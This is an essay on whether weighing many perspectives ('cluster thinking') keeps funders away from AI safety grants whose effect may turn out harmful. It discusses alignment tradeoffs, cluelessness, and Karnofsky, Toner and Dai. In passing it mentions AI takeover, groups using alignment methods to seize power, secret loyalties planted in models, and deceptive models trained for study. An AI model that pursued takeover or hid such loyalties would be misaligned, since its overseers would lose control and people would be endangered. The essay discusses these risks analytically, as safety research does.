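# Whether cluster thinking prevents sign errors in AI interventions or entrenches conventional choices

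## Cluster thinking, crucial considerations and sign errors

A person using cluster thinking looks at a decision from several perspectives, notes which option each one supports, and weighs these conclusions against each other, limiting how much any uncertain one can count. In the alternative, sequence thinking, a person relies on a single model of the world, making a best guess at each step and accepting whatever follows. Both terms come from *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, a 2014 post by Holden Karnofsky on the blog of GiveWell, the charity evaluator he cofounded.

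Karnofsky was defending how GiveWell compared options as different as mosquito nets, research on risky responses to climate change and campaigns against cruelty on factory farms. Its staff rated each option on several criteria and preferred those that did well on many of them, rather than converting them all into one unit of good and picking the biggest number. Some readers found this odd. Karnofsky did not claim the approach was original, and pointed among other things to the psychologist Philip Tetlock's contrast between "foxes", forecasters who draw on many ideas, and "hedgehogs", who rely on one big one.

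The same choice of method comes up in artificial intelligence, where it is often hard to tell whether a well-meant intervention helps at all. Karnofsky has since faced such choices himself. He went on to cofound and run the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. The question is whether cluster thinking keeps people away from harmful AI interventions or mainly pulls them towards what their peers already consider normal.

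### Two charities, two methods

In his own illustration, which doesn't involve AI, Karnofsky compares two charities. Charity A vaccinates children against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea. Charity B does basic research that might improve the odds of people eventually colonizing space.

A sequence thinker estimates lives saved per dollar for each charity. For Charity A, the estimate uses the cost of a vaccination and the drop in a child's risk of death. The sequence thinker halves it because the costs may be too low and the evidence too optimistic, then halves it again for doubts about the organization's competence. For Charity B, the sequence thinker guesses how much the research raises the odds of colonization and multiplies that by the value of colonization in lives. They then cut the result by 95% for sheer guesswork, then by 75% for doubts about competence, 80% because experts seem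 to prefer Charity A, and 95% because charities like A have a better track record.

The cuts leave Charity A with a quarter of its original figure and Charity B with one part in 8,000. B still ranks higher, as it does in Karnofsky's version, if its original figure was more than 2,000 times A's. Anyone who counts all the people who might one day live in space will start with a figure for B far above that threshold.

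A cluster thinker with the same facts sees that the calculation for Charity A looks good, and gives it a lot of weight because it is unlikely to be badly wrong. The calculation for Charity B looks even better, but it is so unreliable that it gets little weight. Charity A also seems better run, experts favour it, and similar charities have done well, so the cluster thinker chooses Charity A.

Both people did the arithmetic, and both took account of track records and expert opinion, so the contrast is not between arithmetic and gut feeling. The sequence thinker used the track record to discount a number, and a large enough number stays large after any discount. The cluster thinker treated the track record as a perspective, meaning any way of judging an action that yields its own verdict. *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (Karnofsky, 2014), a technical companion to the blog post, gives other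 examples, such as whether an action departs from expert opinion or whether it resembles (even superficially) things that worked or failed before.

### Robustness and the limit on weight

How much a perspective should count depends on its robustness, meaning how likely its conclusion is to survive more information and thought. The companion piece illustrates this with two bets, each with an expected value of $50. One pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. The other pays $100 if a business goes public. The investor knows almost nothing about the business, guesses a 60% chance, and lowers that to 50% to be careful. If only one in three of the investor's past investments succeeded, that may well be a reason to refuse the business bet, though not the coin bet, because the estimate for the business rests on so little that fairly crude outside evidence can override it.

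Robustness is different from both precision and probability. The investor could work out the second figure to three decimal places and it would be just as fragile. The investor can also still think the business has an even chance while giving that estimate less weight in the decision.

The weight limit is the rule that a very uncertain perspective can move a decision only a little, however large the effect at stake. Karnofsky's example is a low-certainty argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty. Under the rule it gets no more weight than if the ratio were ten. (The companion piece turns this into a formula, in which a perspective's weight shrinks as its uncertainty grows.)

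The rule looks absurd if applied crudely. Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, asked in the comments whether it might lead someone to support a transparent, well-run opera charity over a vaccination charity of ordinary quality, since the opera charity would do better on most criteria. Karnofsky replied that certainty limits how much weight a perspective can get but doesn't determine its actual weight. Very uncertain arguments can matter only a little, moderately certain ones can matter a lot if the stakes are high, and highly certain ones can matter overwhelmingly. This version is more defensible because it takes the stakes into account, so children's lives outweigh opera when the evidence about the children is solid. It also explains why the two methods agree in some parts of science and engineering, where a single calculation is robust enough to far outweigh every other perspective.

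People often combine cluster thinking with regression to normality, which means demanding stronger support for an argument the stranger its practical conclusion is. Karnofsky described the connection as loose and not necessary, and suggested treating regression to normality as one extra perspective, on which conventional wisdom is right and what seems normal is good. Cluster thinking is possible without that perspective. A funder could weigh a causal model, a survey of experts and a track record, limit the influence of the less reliable ones, and ignore whether colleagues would find the conclusion strange. In practice, though, experts and track records usually provide more information about familiar options, so using them can favor the default even when nobody has included normality as a perspective.

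### Crucial considerations and signs

*Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a 2014 talk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, begins with a hiker in a forest who has a map and a compass. The hiker is making small adjustments, such as working out how much water to pour away to lighten the load, and then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose, so the needle could be pointing anywhere. All the careful reasoning about the route was wasted, and more reasoning of the same kind won't help.

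The loose magnet is a crucial consideration: one that would overturn a conclusion about what to pursue. Often it does so by reversing the conclusion, but it need not, because a loose needle is as likely to point east as south. EA Forum's *Crucial consideration*, a reference entry on a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can, traces the term to a 2007 article. Bostrom worried there that our efforts so far might turn out to be "orthogonal or worse" to the right direction. Orthogonal would mean wasted effort, and worse would mean harm. (Several such considerations can also come one after another and keep flipping the answer, which Bostrom calls a deliberation ladder.)

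Bostrom uses the "sign" of something to mean whether we want more or less of it. This can be hard to determine. He imagined a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list so that nobody has to type in addresses one by one. It costs almost nothing and everyone likes it. But if a more efficient department mainly brings powerful AI slightly sooner, and sooner is worse because it leaves less time to prepare, the mailing list may have made the world worse in expectation. The same reasoning applies much more strongly to grants whose whole purpose is to affect how AI develops.

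A sign error is judging an action to be good on balance when it is harmful, or the reverse. This differs from misjudging the size of a benefit. Suppose a funder expects a project to do 10 units of good. If it does only 4, the funder has overpaid for something worthwhile, but if it does 4 units of harm, a bigger budget and a more capable team will increase the harm.

The reverse error is to turn down a project that would have done 4 units of good. In the arithmetic, this is exactly as bad as funding a project that does 4 units of harm. It is far harder to notice than a harmful grant, which sometimes goes wrong in public, because a project that never started leaves no results to examine.

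### The funder's problem

Suppose a foundation has to decide whether to fund alignment research whose results will be published openly. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) define alignment as the extent to which AI systems act as their developers intended, in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, which addresses governments, international bodies and foundations facing this sort of decision. For example, *The Alignment Project*, a UK AI Security Institute fund launched in 2025, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

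One argument for funding alignment work is that a better-aligned system is less likely to pursue goals that nobody wants or to deceive people, and more likely to refuse a user who asks for help with a bioweapon. Companies may also underspend on this work because they keep much of the profit from AI but would not bear a matching share of the harm from a catastrophe. Bostrom, who in 2014 found it very hard to tell even whether economic growth was good, thought that we want faster progress on controlling AI.

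But a system that does what its developer wants is also a better product. Guest and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It made GPT-4 more useful, so customers may have been willing to pay more for it, which would give its developer, OpenAI, more to spend on the next, more powerful model. Published findings can also help other teams build more capable models. One team that extended how much text a model can take in at once credited ideas from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside these systems. Partial success might also do harm, by making a system safe enough for a company to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for everyone else.

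If an AI system's developer is malicious, making the system more obedient makes it more dangerous. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, a 2026 paper at a leading machine learning conference, makes the related point that methods for preventing harmful output can also serve people who want to censor or manipulate.

Guest and colleagues still favour supporting alignment work, because they think funders can reduce these problems enough to make it highly beneficial. They also doubt that accidental discoveries add much when so many people are trying to build more capable AI on purpose. Alignment researchers seem to agree. *The case for a negative alignment tax* describes a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded researchers, about 70% of whom disagreed that alignment work should not go ahead if it has some chance of advancing capabilities. This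 is evidence in favour of such work, but the respondents' own grants depend on the answer.

The dispute continues in *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong about a narrower plan to make AI better at the skills that alignment research needs. Its author fears that weak conceptual reasoning also holds back AI development in general, so improving it would speed up that development. A critic replied that companies already work so hard on general abilities that outsiders can add little. The author called the work an unnecessarily risky bet, but did not go as far as calling it harmful on balance. So the funder has plausible arguments that the work would help and that it would harm, and some expert support that leans one way.

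### Two claims that can both be true

The first claim to test is that weighing many perspectives makes sign errors rarer. The second is that it favours conventional choices, whatever their sign. A conventional choice is the default, or the option that the decision-maker's peers would find normal, so it depends partly on who those peers are. Any AI grant is a departure for a foundation that has always paid for hospitals, but alignment research is about as normal as a grant can be for one that works on AI safety, and the British fund's backers include several governments as well as OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic.

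These claims are compatible, though people tend to treat them as rivals. Consider a simple example with invented numbers, in which a funder receives 200 proposals. Of the 100 conventional ones, 90 would do good and 10 would do harm. Of the 100 unusual ones, 30 would do good and 70 would do harm. A sequence thinker judges each proposal with a single causal model that gets the sign right 70% of the time. A cluster thinker weighs several perspectives and, in this extreme case, always accepts the conventional proposals and rejects the unusual ones.

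| Method | Harmful projects funded | Good projects refused | Total sign errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One causal model, right 70% of the time | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Perspectives that always add up to convention | 10 | 30 | 40 |

The cluster thinker made fewer errors of both kinds, which is consistent with the first claim. But the sign of any particular proposal made no difference to the decision, which is an extreme case of the second claim. The cluster thinker funded all 10 harmful conventional projects and rejected all 30 good unusual ones. The causal model would have funded only 3 of those harmful projects and rejected only 9 of the good ones.

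This result depends heavily on how often conventional proposals are good. If the harmful share of conventional proposals rises from 10 in 100 to 30 in 100 and the other numbers stay the same, the cluster thinker's advantage disappears. A funder can look up something like that share in medicine or vaccination, but there is much less history to consult for AI grants. The count also treats every error as equally bad, though one refused project could matter more than all the rest combined. Real cluster thinking should do better than this caricature, provided that some of its perspectives give evidence about whether a project helps or harms, and not just whether it is familiar.

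Karnofsky saw part of this danger, conceding that regression to normality can encourage people to conform to "highly problematic beliefs". He proposed using sequence thinking to generate ideas and cluster thinking to choose among existing options, because sequence thinking lets a person follow an argument to a strange conclusion without stopping to ask what everyone else thinks. He also thought sequence thinking was in shorter supply than cluster thinking. He was willing to bet on some ideas that he judged, using cluster thinking, to be probably wrong, as long as the bet helped to test and improve the idea and didn't crowd out a more promising one.

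Because of this division, the funder's list of options matters as much as how the funder weighs them. Besides funding and publishing the research or not funding it, Guest and colleagues raise the option of sharing risky findings only with people who are building safeguards. They warn that this will often be a mistake, since secrecy makes a finding harder to check and build on. But a funder who weighs perspectives on a yes-or-no question will never come across this option. Somebody first has to trace how publication leads to faster AI development and ask which step could be prevented.

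## What it means for an AI intervention to be robustly positive

In the talk that began with the hiker's broken compass, Bostrom said that faster growth of effective altruism, the movement of people who try to do the most good they can, looked "robustly good". In an interview published in October 2025, Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that anyone who wants a small but "robustly positive" impact should maybe work on global poverty or farm animal welfare instead of AI. It isn't obvious that they meant the same thing. Someone who calls an intervention robustly positive could mean any of these:

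- It is unanimous: every perspective favours it.
- It is positive on balance: the perspectives in favour outweigh the ones against.
- It is stable: its good sign would survive more information and thought.
- It is positive on all reasonable odds: its expected value is above zero on every assignment of probabilities that a reasonable person could hold given the evidence.

An intervention that is positive from every perspective is also positive on balance, however the funder weights the perspectives. Otherwise, passing one test guarantees very little about passing the others.

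### One grant, four tests

Suppose a foundation is deciding whether to fund openly published alignment research. Its causal model, its advisers and a survey of researchers all support the grant, but the track record of similar work doesn't, because an earlier alignment method probably sped up AI development. The grant is then positive on balance, though not every line of evidence supports it.

Now suppose that all four perspectives support it, but all of them take for granted that AI developers mean well. Someone points out that a malicious developer could use the findings too, and every verdict reverses. The grant was unanimous but not stable. (A hiker who plans three routes with the same broken compass will also find that they agree.)

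The grant has a positive expected value at the funder's best guess, but a negative one at some other reasonable odds. Suppose it either helps, which does 10 units of good, or mainly speeds up AI, which does 8 units of harm. If *p* is the probability that it helps, its expected value is 10*p* − 8(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above about 44%. The funder's best guess is 52.5%, which gives an expected value of +1.45. But the funder can't rule out any probability between 35% and 70%, and over that range the expected value runs from −1.7 to +4.6.

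A year of study might narrow the range to between 50% and 70%. The lowest expected value would then be +1, so the grant would pass. It could still be unstable, because these probabilities only cover the outcomes the funder has thought of. If malicious developers cause 3 units of harm that nobody had counted, the range of expected values becomes −2 to +1.6.

Stability is also the one property the funder can't check today. Whether the sign would stay the same after ten more years of thought depends on what people discover by then, so the funder can at most estimate the chance that it will.

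### How safety work can backfire

Karnofsky gave alignment research as an example of something that "seems really nice" and then described several ways it could do harm. A new method might work well but lead people to consider the problem solved and move on too early. Or it might fail after exciting researchers so much that they abandoned another approach that would have worked. A track record offers little protection against this, because nobody sees the results of the abandoned approach.

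The host, Rob Wiblin, added that a group of people could use alignment methods to make AI systems reliably obey them, and then seize power. Karnofsky agreed. He also worried about more basic confusions, such as whether AI systems might have better values than the humans controlling them, and about very small accidents, such as a good safety researcher annoying the wrong person.

Even a policy that keeps options open can backfire. Karnofsky argues that giving a government the power to restrict AI later is not neutral, even though the government doesn't have to use it, because nobody knows who will hold that power or what they will want.

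In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) generalized the worry about false security. Company leaders and policymakers understand "legible" safety problems and are unlikely to allow an AI system's release while these seem unsolved. They may allow a release despite "illegible" problems, which are harder to understand. One example, from Dai's follow-up *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, is the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy. If leaders behave this way, solving a legible problem removes an obstacle to release and leaves less time for the illegible ones. Dai concluded that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value, and that making illegible problems easier to understand is better.

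This also means a project can change sign partway through. Work on an obscure problem may be valuable until leaders start to take it seriously, after which solving it brings the release forward.

The argument depends heavily on leaders waiting to release their systems until the obvious problems are solved. One commenter doubted that they would, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If companies release their systems regardless, solving the obvious problems makes those systems safer without bringing their release forward. Dai's argument therefore applies more strongly to cautious companies than to reckless ones. Dai also considered a reply, based on the views of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that work on legible problems can build the skills needed for less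 legible ones. That seems right in some cases, but each project needs evidence that the skills carry over.

Helen Toner described a conflict between two kinds of safety in a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Toner leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, and used to sit on OpenAI's board. People who fear an AI takeover often want only a few AI projects, because a few can coordinate and be regulated more easily. But that would leave an extremely powerful technology with a small group, which has historically gone badly for everyone else.

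How bad this trade is depends on the odds. Suppose that restricting AI to a single project halves the risk of an AI takeover but adds 5 percentage points to the risk that some group seizes power, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the takeover risk at 50% expects the policy to remove 25 points of risk and add 5. Someone who puts it at 0.1% expects the policy to remove 0.05 points and add 5. The policy is net positive only if the takeover risk is above 10%. Wiblin said that similarly informed people hold views across that whole range, from 0.1% to 50%, so the policy is far from positive on all reasonable odds.

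Toner rejected both concentrating AI and spreading it as widely as possible, and looked for measures that would help under either view. These included transparency from AI companies, more technical expertise in government, better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, and basic research into how AI systems work. Wiblin suggested methods for finding hidden goals in a model, which could expose both goals that emerged by accident and secret loyalties that were planted deliberately. Such measures could still create false security, but a funder has more reason to expect them to do good because their sign doesn't depend on whether takeover or concentration is the greater danger.

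### Why Karnofsky wants the work done anyway

Wiblin asked whether people can be at least 60% confident that a safety project does more good than harm, or whether the odds are more like 51 to 49. Karnofsky said he tends to think "it's worse than 51/49", at least for people trying to improve the whole long-run future. He expects the odds to look closer to even as we learn more. Yet in the same interview he listed 39 projects he wants people to take on, including training deceptive AI models to study deception, and preventing anyone from building secret loyalties into a model.

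His reason is the size of the stakes. He told listeners that the work may be "51/49 on maybe the most important thing that will ever happen to humanity". Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an AI project will do either 1,000 units of good or 1,000 of harm, and a poverty project will do either 10 units of good or 10 of harm. If the AI project has a 51% chance of doing good and the poverty project has a 95% chance, their expected values are 20 and 9. The AI project's expected value is about twice the poverty project's, but it would be a hundred times as large if both were certain to do good. This fits Karnofsky's view that AI is probably the most important cause, though not by orders of magnitude, because its sign is so uncertain.

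This argument supports working on AI without claiming that the work is robustly positive, and it is surprisingly close to sequence thinking. The whole advantage comes from multiplying huge stakes by a very small edge, and if the true odds are 49 to 51, the AI project is worth −20. But Karnofsky doesn't accept everything this multiplication implies. He wouldn't want someone to give up an incredible opportunity in global poverty for mediocre AI work that they disliked.

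He also distinguished between one project and a whole field. If many people each have a slightly better than even chance of helping, and their mistakes don't all go the same way, their combined effect is much more likely to be good. With 101 independent projects of equal size, each with a 51% chance of helping, the total is positive about 58% of the time. With 10,001 it is positive about 98% of the time. A funder with a large portfolio can therefore be more confident of doing good than any of its grantees, unless the grantees all rely on the same mistaken assumption.

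Confidence also depends on scope. Wiblin thought some safety work might have 60/40 odds of looking worthwhile in 20 to 50 years, and Karnofsky largely accepted that a narrower aim justifies more confidence. It is much safer to claim that an intervention makes hidden backdoors easier to find than that it improves the next billion years.

### The objection from cluelessness

Anthony DiGiovanni, a critic of the usual case for AI safety work, collected the warnings from Karnofsky, Toner and Dai in *Quotes* and reached a bleaker conclusion than they did. He doubts that anyone can weigh the upsides and downsides of an AI safety intervention precisely enough to say whether it is good or bad in expectation without making an arbitrary judgment. Avoiding the known downsides isn't enough, because there are probably other downsides and upsides that nobody has discovered.

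In her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves argued that we can reasonably ignore some unpredictable effects of our actions. Helping a stranger across the road may change who meets whom and eventually who is born, but we have no more reason to expect a future tyrant than a future saint. Other cases are harder because we have specific reasons pointing in both directions. Saving children's lives, for example, affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this makes the future better and that it makes it worse. Alignment research looks like one of these harder cases.

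*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) argues from three premises that we aren't justified in preferring any action to any other because of its total consequences for everyone. First, to justify such a preference, we must have grounds to expect that an ideal version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give the preferred action a higher expected value. Second, we have no such grounds if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse. Third, our understanding is that coarse, partly because a phrase like "AI takeover" covers very different futures and partly because some outcomes have never occurred to us.

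An AI intervention is robustly positive, roughly, if its expected value is positive under every reasonable set of probabilities. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), DiGiovanni argued that we shouldn't rank two strategies when neither is better under every plausible way of filling in the details. Philosophers call the underlying principle the maximality rule. In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Andreas Mogensen had already argued that the rule is in tension with many of effective altruism's priorities.

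The argument applies just as much to refusing the grant, or to building a hospital, if the funder judges those by their total consequences too. A funder who hears that alignment research isn't robustly positive and falls back on the usual causes has tested only one of the options. DiGiovanni leaves room for other reasons for choosing, such as honesty and compassion. He also notes that anyone who thinks it acceptable to set aside the consequences they are clueless about should arguably favour causes with near-term benefits. This might lead the funder back to hospitals, but it relies on a further moral premise that needs its own defence.

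### Replies to the objection

DiGiovanni argues that not knowing whether unknown effects are good or bad is different from having equal reasons to expect either, so we can't assume they cancel out. Discovering one new effect also gives us evidence about the rest, which breaks the symmetry.

DiGiovanni also considers an objection he credits to Ngo, that ordinary decisions involve coarse models and unknown possibilities too, yet we aren't clueless about them. He replies that we understand everyday mechanisms much better and have a history of success with them, whereas efforts to improve the whole future have repeatedly run into considerations that reversed their sign. The distinction is reasonable, but as Jim Buhler points out in *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026), it doesn't tell us where to draw the line between the two. A narrow AI project with quick feedback could well fall on the everyday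 side if the funder judges it by its narrow aim.

Magnus Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, criticized the maximality rule itself. Suppose that a grant does enormous good on nearly every reasonable assignment of probabilities and slight harm on one. Under the rule, that one assignment is enough to rule out preferring the grant. Vinding would let preferences come in degrees. One of his example formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' expected-value ranges by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. The grant that ranged from −1.7 to +4.6 has a midpoint of 1.45 and a half-width of 3.15, so it scores 0.46 against doing nothing, which has a fixed value of zero. A score of 1 would mean that no reasonable assignment made the grant harmful.

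But the ends of the range are guesses. A low end of −6 might be just as plausible, and it would lower the midpoint to −0.7 and reverse the preference. Vinding accepts that some comparisons will stay too vague to settle, but expects far fewer of them than under the maximality rule.

Vinding's essay shared second place in a competition for replies to DiGiovanni, and the entries appear in EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). The philosopher Elliott Thornley won by arguing that even DiGiovanni's framework rules some options out. Suppose that publishing everything is worth +4 on one set of odds and −4 on another, that withholding everything is the reverse, and that a clumsy compromise is worth −1 on both. Tossing a coin between publishing and withholding has an expected value of zero on either set, so the compromise is a mistake whichever set is right. Thornley would discard such options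 and choose one that is uniquely best on some reasonable set of odds. A judge objected that this is very thin support for a choice. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be uniquely best on one set of odds, while another set makes staying terrible and favours leaving to campaign for a pause.

The competition drew 76 essays, but they did not significantly change the judges' minds, according to *Results* (Will Aldred, 2026). That is weak evidence that the objection is sound, because the three judges included Mogensen and DiGiovanni himself. Vinding's reply seems to weaken the inference from "harmful on some reasonable odds" to "no reason to prefer it". But calling an intervention robustly positive usually suggests much more than a slight preference based on vague numbers.

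### Bostrom's guesses, twelve years later

In his 2014 talk, Bostrom listed things we might want more or less of. He called the list very tentative and expected disagreement. Several of his guesses now look less secure, including his view that AI should arrive a little more slowly, which has become the subject of a large dispute. Dai's argument also counts directly against Bostrom's wish for faster progress on controlling AI, when that progress is on problems that leaders already understand.

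His best guess was that the leading AI project should be many years ahead of the next one, so that it could slow down near the end and add safety measures. Toner's worry applies here, because nobody could check the project's power during those years. She thinks many people in AI safety still assume the answer is a single well-managed project. Karnofsky would like the United States to keep a lead, partly so that it could negotiate a safety deal from a position of strength, but he opposes using the lead to crush everyone else. So whether a large lead is good or bad seems to depend on who has it and what they do with it.

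Bostrom called the growth of effective altruism robustly good. He probably didn't mean that no later argument could overturn this, because elsewhere in the talk he called it "robustly desirable" to improve civilization's capacity to deliberate wisely, and immediately conceded that a crucial consideration might show this to be wrong. His use of "robustly" is closer to "positive on balance" than to "stable against new arguments".

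Vinding offers some support for a modest version of Bostrom's guess. He argues that new considerations have reversed the sign of specific, large interventions more often than the sign of quiet efforts to improve our estimates and build up flexible resources, such as money and people. DiGiovanni replied that these efforts would probably also have large unintended effects on the long-term future, and that we understand those effects no better. Toner, who comes from the same intellectual circle as many people in AI safety, thinks this shared background contributes to groupthink.

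The movement's effect on AI also depends on where its new members go to work. Karnofsky thinks if everyone who shares his fears left the AI companies, progress would slow slightly and the world would be worse off. Some critics of Anthropic think its efforts to stay at the frontier encourage a race that could cancel out the benefits of its safety research. If they are right, a bigger movement could do harm by sending more talented people to such companies.

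## Why weighing many perspectives should prevent sign errors

The argument that cluster thinking prevents sign errors has four premises:

1. In a long chain of reasoning, one missing or misjudged step can make a harmful action look good.
2. The considerations that a person hasn't thought of tend to count against unusual actions.
3. Expert opinion and track records partly predict those considerations.
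4. Different perspectives err in partly different ways, so they are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

Most of this reasoning comes from Karnofsky's 2014 GiveWell post, which makes several overlapping arguments. Their premises vary in strength, and the one about unusual actions applies least well to AI.

### One wrong step

Karnofsky's example is the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, freezing people when they die in the hope of reviving them later. Hanson lists ten propositions that together imply signing up, and gives each a 50% to 80% chance. The chance that all ten hold is then between 0.1% and 11%. But if just one of them really has a chance of 1 in 100,000, the combined chance is at most about 1 in 750,000, however carefully Hanson estimated the other nine.

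An overlooked obstacle like this shrinks a benefit without turning it into a harm. The sign changes only if the action also does harm whether or not the plan works. Suppose a grant for alignment research does 10 units of good if five steps all succeed, and speeds up AI slightly in any case, which does 2 units of harm. If the funder gives each step an 80% chance, the grant's expected value is +1.3. If one of the steps really has a 40% chance, the expected value is −0.4, so the funder got the sign wrong by misjudging one of the five probabilities.

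Other perspectives can reveal this error because they don't depend on the funder's estimate. An adviser who has watched companies ignore safety research may oppose the grant without seeing that estimate.

But a model can also leave out a way for a project to succeed. Suppose a funder rejects a rule that makes AI companies report accidents, because the funder thinks it achieves nothing unless a much stronger law follows. If the reports would also help courts and insurers, the funder has underestimated the rule. So knowing that models are incomplete isn't enough to tell whether they overestimate or underestimate unusual projects.

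### Which way the missing considerations point

Karnofsky thinks people usually overestimate the benefit of departing from what others have already tried. They forget a condition their plan depends on, or are too optimistic about one, and so expect the plan to work more often than it will. He compares them to an amateur stock trader, who should assume that a brilliant reason for buying a share is worth nothing, because better-informed people have been looking at the same share.

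A statistical effect called the optimizer's curse gives another reason, and it applies even to people whose estimates have no bias. *Optimizer's curse*, a forum page, illustrates it with three options that are all worth zero. If the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three will average 0.85, so someone who picks the top option will usually be disappointed.

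The curse gets worse when some estimates are less reliable than others. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), simulated a choice among 15 "grounded" charities and 15 "speculative" ones. Both kinds had true effects centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 for the grounded charities and 200 for the speculative ones. Choosing the highest estimate meant choosing a speculative charity 93% of the time, and that choice was usually wrong. Always choosing the grounded charity with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives.

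Half the charities in this simulation do harm, so we can also use it to study sign errors. A speculative charity estimated to save 400 lives has about a 19% chance of being harmful, compared with about 1 in 6,000 for a grounded charity estimated to save 200.

The remedy, from the 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler that named the curse, is to shrink each estimate towards a prior guess, here zero. The grounded estimates keep 80% of their size and the speculative ones keep 20%. titotal found that choosing between the top charity of each kind then gave the right answer 75% of the time, up from about 30%.

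But shrinking an estimate towards zero never changes its sign. The estimate of 400 becomes 80, which is still positive. Shrinking helps a funder rank projects, but it doesn't change whether a given project looks helpful or harmful. That changes only if another perspective gives a negative estimate. The optimizer's curse is therefore a good reason to doubt that a strange project is as valuable as it looks, but a much weaker reason to think it does harm.

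The right amount of shrinking also depends on how much the projects really differ. If the true effects of speculative charities were four times as spread out too, their estimates should get the same discount as the grounded ones. One commenter in the forum discussion of *The best cause will disappoint you* thought that causes differ so much in impact that the curse is a fairly minor problem. It is hard to tell whether this is true of AI grants, because nobody has a list of their true effects to compare with the estimates.

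### What experts and track records add

When Karnofsky expects that an action's main effects will be ones he hasn't thought of, he uses expert opinion to predict whether the arguments he is missing would favor it. This makes sense because an expert may have seen similar plans fail without being able to say why, and a track record reflects every cause of past failures, including those that nobody identified. Karnofsky gives the example of being offered Apple stock at half its market price. He could be confident that this was a good deal without having any idea what the stock would be worth later.

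He similarly claims that following ordinary morality often turns out well for reasons nobody foresaw, and that breaking it often turns out badly.

Weighing many perspectives works best when people have learned from their results. Traders find out that they misjudged a stock when they lose money, but researchers may never find out that they misjudged whether an alignment method would bring dangerous systems closer. Karnofsky also admits that he initially resisted several ideas he later considered extremely important, including some people's views on the most worrying global catastrophes. He had seen them as naive chains of logic and hadn't realized how much work had gone into them. A cluster thinker has to judge how robust each argument is, and an outsider can easily get this wrong.

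The premise that perspectives err differently has the best evidence. If three perspectives are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 78% of the time. Karnofsky's post for GiveWell quotes the forecaster Nate Silver, who reports a good deal of evidence that group forecasts are more accurate than individual ones. Real perspectives usually overlap, though. Karnofsky gives four reasons to bet on a baseball team: it wins most of its games, its pitcher has a winning record, it is playing at home, and its opponent is weak. The first two overlap because a pitcher's record depends partly on how well the team plays.

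A commenter on *The best cause will disappoint you* raised a more serious problem. The forecasting evidence is about averaging predictions, whereas cluster thinking means weighing verdicts about what to do. A funder could average predictions exactly as good forecasters do and still base the decision on one huge number. Suppose a project is worth +400 if an explicit model is right, which has a 10% chance, and −1.5 otherwise. The average is about +39, so the funder goes ahead.

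Karnofsky argues that if one component of a forecasting system gave a figure ten billion times larger than the rest, its builders would look for a coding error. That is a good reason to distrust extreme outliers, but it doesn't justify limiting the weight of every uncertain argument.

### Drunk people and fanatics

Karnofsky asks us to imagine someone who is drunk, knows it, and has thought of an argument for jumping from a height. A sequence thinker could discount the argument because of the drunkenness, but would have to guess the size of the discount while drunk. If the claimed benefit is large enough, jumping will still seem worthwhile. A cluster thinker can follow a rule that no argument this shaky justifies something so strange and dangerous, whatever the claimed benefit, and so doesn't need to make a good estimate while drunk.

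Karnofsky accepts that the comparison applies less well to people with good reason to trust their own judgment. But he thinks it is easy for people to overrate their own rationality, especially if they judge it by the quality of their arguments rather than by what they have achieved.

Karnofsky also says that some violent fanatics seem to have let one overriding goal justify actions that broke all their other principles. He thinks it is sometimes right to do clear and immediate harm for a distant benefit, but that the worse the means, the more robust the case for the ends should be. It isn't enough for the benefit to be larger than the harm. Cluster thinking makes this standard easier to apply because the objection to an obvious harm is robust and the case for a distant benefit usually isn't. It doesn't fully protect against fanaticism, since a fanatic can be very confident in a bad theory.

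Vitalik Buterin (2025), a cofounder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, expressed a similar worry in *Galaxy brain resistance*. He calls a style of thinking galaxy brain resistant if people can't easily misuse it to justify whatever they already wanted. He criticizes arguments from the AI, effective altruism and cryptocurrency communities for proving too much. To guard against this, he recommends holding moral principles that override slick reasoning and avoiding incentives that would distort one's judgment. For example, he advises people who want to work on AI safety not to join a company that is speeding up progress on the most advanced autonomous AI.

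Buterin's rule is stricter than cluster thinking. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, could treat the rule as one perspective and still decide that other considerations outweigh it. A strict rule is harder to rationalize breaking, but it gives the wrong answer whenever an exception is justified. If Karnofsky is right that the world would be worse off with everyone who shares his fears gone from the AI companies, following the rule would be a sign error.

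Cluster thinking may not pass Buterin's test either. In a 2014 comment on Karnofsky's post, Toner noted that weighing many outside views looks much like rationalization, in which a person whose argument has failed produces another one. Karnofsky replied that the two are often hard to tell apart and that he mistakes each for the other. A funder who can choose both the perspectives and their weights has a lot of freedom to reach the verdict they wanted. With a single written calculation, critics can at least see which number to attack. So cluster thinking probably protects people better from someone else's clever argument than from their own wishful thinking.

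### The formula

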